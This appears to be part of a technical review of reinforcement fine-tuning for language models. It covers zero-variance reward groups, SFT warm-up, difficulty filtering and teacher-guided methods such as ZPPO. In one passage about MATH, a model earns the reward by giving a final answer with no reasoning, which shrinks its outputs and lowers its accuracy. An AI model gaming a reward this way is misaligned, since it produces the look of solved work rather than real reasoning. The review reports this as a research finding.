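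A group of outputs with zero reward variance does not prove that the expected gradient is near zero. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about 66% of its groups of eight will contain no correct answer, even though the true reward standard deviation is 0.22. A larger group would often include a success. To find inputs with much lower variance, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used 512 outputs per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and identified 190 MATH problems on which the outputs were all correct or all wrong. If all 512 outputs are wrong, the model's chance of answering that problem correctly is probably below 0.6%.

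Training on those 190 problems produced no reward signal, but the model's parameters could still change. Many versions of GRPO penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the gradient of this penalty does not vanish when the advantages are zero. On the 190 problems, the penalty dominated the updates, and it holds the model near its starting point without teaching it the answers.

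The same study of difficulty compared training on different parts of MATH. For all three models, training on problems that the initial model solved in some but not all of eight attempts gave slightly better average results than training on the full dataset. Training on problems it failed in all eight gave worse results, by more than ten points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Low variance can explain why the models learned little from these problems, but not, by itself, why training on them made the models worse.

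Part of the damage came from the rare successes. On one geometry problem, the model earned the reward by giving the right final answer with no reasoning. Training on that problem alone cut the average output from 511 tokens to 46 and lowered accuracy on a test set of 500 MATH problems from 65% to 48%.

Errors in the answer key also caused some failures. In one problem, the model correctly calculated that 14 days of pills cost 574 dollars in total, but the checker marked this wrong because the answer key gave the cost of a single day. If every output in a group gave the model's answer, the group would count as a complete failure, and a stronger gradient towards the answer in the key would make the model worse.

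## Trials of remedies, from supervised fine-tuning to changed objectives

Razin and colleagues tried four remedies on NarrativeQA, ToTTo and CommonGen, the three GRUE datasets with the most low-variance inputs. The three that adjusted RFT itself did not raise the training reward. The fourth, a phase of SFT before RFT, raised it a great deal.

### Adjusting RFT

The group did not expect a higher learning rate to help, because it scales every input's contribution equally.

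The other two adjustments spread the model's probability over more outputs. Raising the temperature divides all the token scores by a number above 1 before softmax, which narrows the gaps between them. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus to the objective for less predictable output. Either can make the expected gradient larger, but Razin and colleagues argue that it will probably not point towards better outputs, because there are so many possible outputs. Suppose one token scores 14 points above 30,000 others. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the others' combined probability from 2.4% to 96%. The model then writes mostly random tokens, and the one token that would begin a good answer still has a probability of only 0.003%.

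On NarrativeQA, the average training reward started at 0.110 and ended as follows:

| Setting | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| Default RFT | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Temperature 1.5, 2 and 2.5 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
| Entropy bonus weighted 0.01, 0.1 and 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| SFT, then default RFT | 0.537 |

No adjustment beat the default on the other two datasets either, and on ToTTo the two highest learning rates drove the reward to zero.

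The group changed one setting at a time and tried only three values of each. Even the smallest increase in the learning rate, tenfold, damaged the model, so the runs do not show what doubling it would do. The argument that a learning rate scales the updates from all inputs alike is better evidence against raising it than the experiment is.

### A small amount of supervised fine-tuning

The success of SFT followed by RFT does not by itself support the gradient explanation, because SFT also teaches the task. On NarrativeQA, SFT alone reached 0.493, which is 90% of the total improvement. The table compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RFT, on the training inputs and on inputs held out from training:

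| Dataset | Training, SFT | Training, SFT + RFT | Held out, SFT | Held out, SFT + RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | 0.493 | 0.537 | 0.537 | 0.544 |
| ToTTo | 0.305 | 0.342 | 0.443 | 0.439 |
| CommonGen | 0.224 | 0.265 | 0.308 | 0.319 |

RFT added about 0.04 to the training reward each time, but the reward on held-out inputs rose little, and not at all on ToTTo. Razin and colleagues focus mainly on the training reward because they ask whether RFT can maximise it at all. For someone choosing a training method, though, these results give little reason to run RFT after full SFT.

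In a second, more informative trial, the group cut the SFT phase to 40% of its usual steps and 1% of its labelled inputs. On NarrativeQA, RFT then reached 96% of the reward it had reached after full SFT. The partly trained model had started RFT with a noticeably lower reward than the fully trained one, so RFT must have made up most of the difference. If SFT helped only by teaching the task, cutting it this far should have left a lasting gap. The short phase also considerably reduced the number of inputs with a low reward standard deviation, as it must if the gradient explanation is correct.

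The paper estimates that RFT became roughly 5 to 18 times more effective after SFT, measured by the change in reward during RFT. This multiple is hard to interpret because RFT without SFT slightly lowered the average reward on this dataset. The absolute gains are clearer. RFT raised the reward by about 0.04 after full SFT, and by more after the short SFT phase.

The partial trial still doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. A few SFT steps probably teach T5-base to answer the question instead of continuing the passage. Good outputs then become likely enough to increase the expected gradient and also to appear in PPO's samples, so better exploration would produce the same result. The experiments with exact gradients rule out exploration as the cause, but only for small classifiers.

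### Too much supervised fine-tuning

SFT beyond the small amount needed can do harm. Aphale and Liu (2026) found one such case in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, on 5,000 problems with worked solutions, and saved it at five points between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each saved version with 400 steps of GRPO in groups of eight, rewarding a program only if it passed every test. They repeated the whole experiment with three random seeds.

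Increasing SFT from one pass to 5.8 raised the share of single attempts that succeeded before GRPO from 15.1% to 18.7%. But it lowered the best score reached during GRPO, measured as the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, from 0.806 to 0.481. The gap was much smaller in a more careful evaluation at the end of training, with 128 attempts per problem, where the model with one pass of SFT scored 0.597 and the model with 5.8 scored 0.553.

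Aphale and Liu blame vanishing gradients. They argue that long SFT makes a model's outputs so alike that they all earn the same reward. In one run, the most heavily trained version was succeeding in only 2% of attempts by step 200, and they calculate that 85% of its groups would then have zero reward variance. They did not count the groups, but the measured test scores agree with the calculation, since ten attempts at a problem all failed about 82% of the time.

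However, the loss of gradient came too late to have started the decline. Before GRPO, the most heavily trained version, which later collapsed, failed all ten attempts slightly less often than the least trained one (about 30% of the time versus 34%). Something else lowered its success rate, and the missing gradient can at most explain why it stayed low. Even then, its ten-attempt score recovered from 0.176 to 0.331 by step 400.

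Label smoothing, a change to SFT that gives every token in the vocabulary a small share of the target probability, raised the success rate before GRPO to 60%, where reward variance is close to its maximum. Yet this version did worst of all under GRPO, with a best ten-attempt score of 0.214. High reward variance at the start was not enough to keep training healthy, which makes low variance more doubtful as the diagnosis.

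The second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, showed no such reversal. Its four versions began GRPO with success rates of 35% to 41%, and all improved slightly. Aphale and Liu calculate that most groups of eight have zero variance when the success rate is below 8.3%, and most groups of 16 when it is below 4.2%, so doubling the group size only halves this threshold.

### Starting without supervised fine-tuning

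DeepSeek-R1-Zero looks like a counterexample to the need for SFT, because it became a strong reasoner without any. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO directly from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. According to DeepSeek's 2025 report, its success rate on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training.

The theory does not predict a stall from that starting point. A success rate of 15.6% gives a reward standard deviation of 0.36 and is nearly twice the 8.3% threshold. If all the problems were equally hard, only about 26% of groups of eight would have zero variance. But some problems are much harder than others, so the average could include many that the model never solved. Those problems would contribute little gradient at first, but the rest would supply plenty, and learning from the easier problems could raise the success rate on the harder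 ones.

On NarrativeQA, T5-base rarely attempted the task, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base could already do its task some of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that SFT is unnecessary for a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time, but it is not evidence about inputs on which nearly every output fails.

### Choosing the inputs

Much of the later work aims to avoid using computing time on inputs that give no gradient, rather than to restore their gradient. DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which discards every zero-variance group and samples outputs for more inputs until the batch is full. The batch then contains only groups that can give a gradient, but the model has already generated the discarded outputs, and generation is the step that takes the most computing time.

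Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*, avoid this cost by predicting difficulty in advance. A small network reads each problem and estimates the model's current success rate, learning from the results of the GRPO run as it proceeds. After 100 steps of practice it begins to filter, keeping problems with an estimated success rate between 20% and 80%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

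| Method | Accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| GRPO with predicted difficulty | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO with predicted difficulty instead of dynamic sampling | 40.3% | 530 |

The last row suggests that DAPO's advantage over GRPO comes partly from its other changes. On a larger model, using predicted difficulty raised GRPO's score by 0.3 to 1.5 points, with the smallest gain on the dataset where most problems already suited the model.

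Filtering makes training more efficient, but it does not directly help with the inputs that worried Razin and colleagues. A problem that the model never solves stays out of training until training on other problems enables the model to solve it at least occasionally.

### Learning from failed groups

With small models, every output can fail in most groups, so filtering out those groups discards most of what the model generates. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *COPO* and compare inputs with each other instead. If the inputs in a batch have a mean reward of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3, every output in a completely failed group gets an advantage of −1.33. COPO gives this signal more weight when the outputs in a group agree on their final answer.

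The advantage is no longer zero, but it is the same for every output in the group, so the resulting updates should largely cancel over many visits to the same input. Any lasting effect must come from the weighting, which most strongly penalizes wrong answers that the model keeps repeating.

According to Yu and colleagues, RL-ZVP instead builds nonzero advantages from each token's entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was when it wrote that token. This also gives feedback on failed outputs without supplying a correct one. Suppose each complete output has its own score, and training cuts the total probability of the failed outputs from 10% to 5%. Softmax then multiplies every other probability by about 1.06. A correct output with a probability of 0.0001 rises to 0.000106, and nearly all the freed probability goes to other wrong outputs.

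### Changing the objective

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method that gives rare successes more weight. If p is the probability that the model answers an input correctly, ordinary RFT follows the gradient of p. The new method approximates the gradient of log p, which equals the gradient of p, divided by p. This brings RFT closer to SFT, whose loss also uses the logarithm of a probability.

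The method estimates the gradient from samples because p isn't known exactly. If K of N outputs are correct, it sums the log-probability gradients of the correct ones and divides by K, whereas ordinary policy gradient would divide by N. It then subtracts the average gradient over all N outputs to reduce noise.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the methods differ only in how strongly they weight the gap between the average log-probability gradients of correct and wrong outputs. GRPO multiplies it by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows, and Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, multiplies it by the variance. For the maximum likelihood method, the same algebra gives 1 − K/N whenever K is at least one. With 16 outputs, the multipliers are:

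| Correct outputs | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

A single success counts about four times as much as in GRPO. When there are no successes, there is nothing to average and K is zero, so the algorithm makes no update.

The zero in the first row limits how much the method can help on the hardest inputs. When p is small, a group contains a success with probability of only about Np, so the expected gradient is at most N times the ordinary one, not 1/p times. With p = 0.0001 and 16 outputs per group, the gradient grows by a factor of at most 16 instead of 10,000, and 99.8% of groups still produce no update.

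The changed objective helps when successes are rare but do occur. In an ImageNet classification test, ordinary policy gradient made no real progress from a low initial success rate, while the new method came close to ordinary supervised training with enough samples. The new method also matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks with two Qwen3 base models. But in a maze-solving test, the researchers first trained their model briefly with supervision so that its success rate would not start at zero.

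Heavier weighting also has drawbacks. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) generalises the method to divide by any power of p and shows mathematically that dividing by p itself is not always best. Relying on a few rare successes makes the gradient noisier, and a training step may achieve little on the inputs weighted most heavily. Rare successes can also be lucky guesses, like the geometry answers given without reasoning that damaged the model trained on MATH.

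### Teacher solutions

A stronger model, the teacher, can supply correct outputs when the student produces none. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Distill Where You Fail*, use ordinary GRPO except on inputs where all the student's outputs fail. On those inputs they run SFT on the teacher's correct solutions, which amounts to applying the 2023 remedy only where GRPO has no signal. They also reward the student for tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, with more weight on problems the teacher solves reliably.

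Across three pairs of students and teachers, this raised average accuracy over GRPO by 1.3 to 3.8 points in mathematics and 7 to 12 points in programming. RL-ZVP scored below GRPO on mathematics in all three pairs but above it on programming in two. In a separate test, one student trained only to imitate the teacher's token probabilities learned more from the 3.6% of problems on which the student always failed and the teacher always succeeded than from the full set.

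Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* that training directly on teacher solutions can harm other abilities. When the student fails a problem more than half the time, their method, ZPPO, instead adds two solutions to the input, a correct one from the teacher and a wrong one from the student, without labels showing which is correct. A second version of the input lists the student's wrong answers. The student then writes its own solutions and learns from their rewards, and ZPPO repeats hard problems for further practice.

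They trained Qwen3.5 students on problems with images and tested them on language, image and video benchmarks. The table gives average scores for the student with two billion parameters. All the trained versions also practised hard problems repeatedly:

| Method | Language | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.3 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| GRPO | 47.4 | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| GRPO with twice as many outputs | 47.6 | 59.7 | 62.0 |
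| DAPO's dynamic sampling, trained for twice as long | 47.2 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| RL-ZVP | 47.5 | 59.5 | 62.0 |
| ReLIFT (SFT on teacher solutions to failed problems) | 47.1 | 60.4 | 61.5 |
| ZPPO | 50.4 | 62.0 | 63.2 |

The methods without a teacher all finished within about half a point of GRPO. ReLIFT improved the image scores but slightly lowered the other two, while ZPPO improved all three. The clearest difference was on problems that the student failed on every attempt when they first entered the practice pool. Of those it saw again, the student came to solve 28% at least half the time without help under ZPPO, compared with 4% under GRPO.

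ZPPO's developers obtained these results in their own training setup, and ZPPO had help from a 27-billion-parameter teacher. Its advantage also depended on how it presented the solutions. When the developers labelled the two candidates as correct and wrong, the student solved 67% of the altered problems from the start, so reward variance was close to its maximum. But the student mostly copied the correct candidate and ended up below GRPO on all three sets of benchmarks. On problems that the teacher cannot solve either, ZPPO has only the student's own wrong answers to show it.
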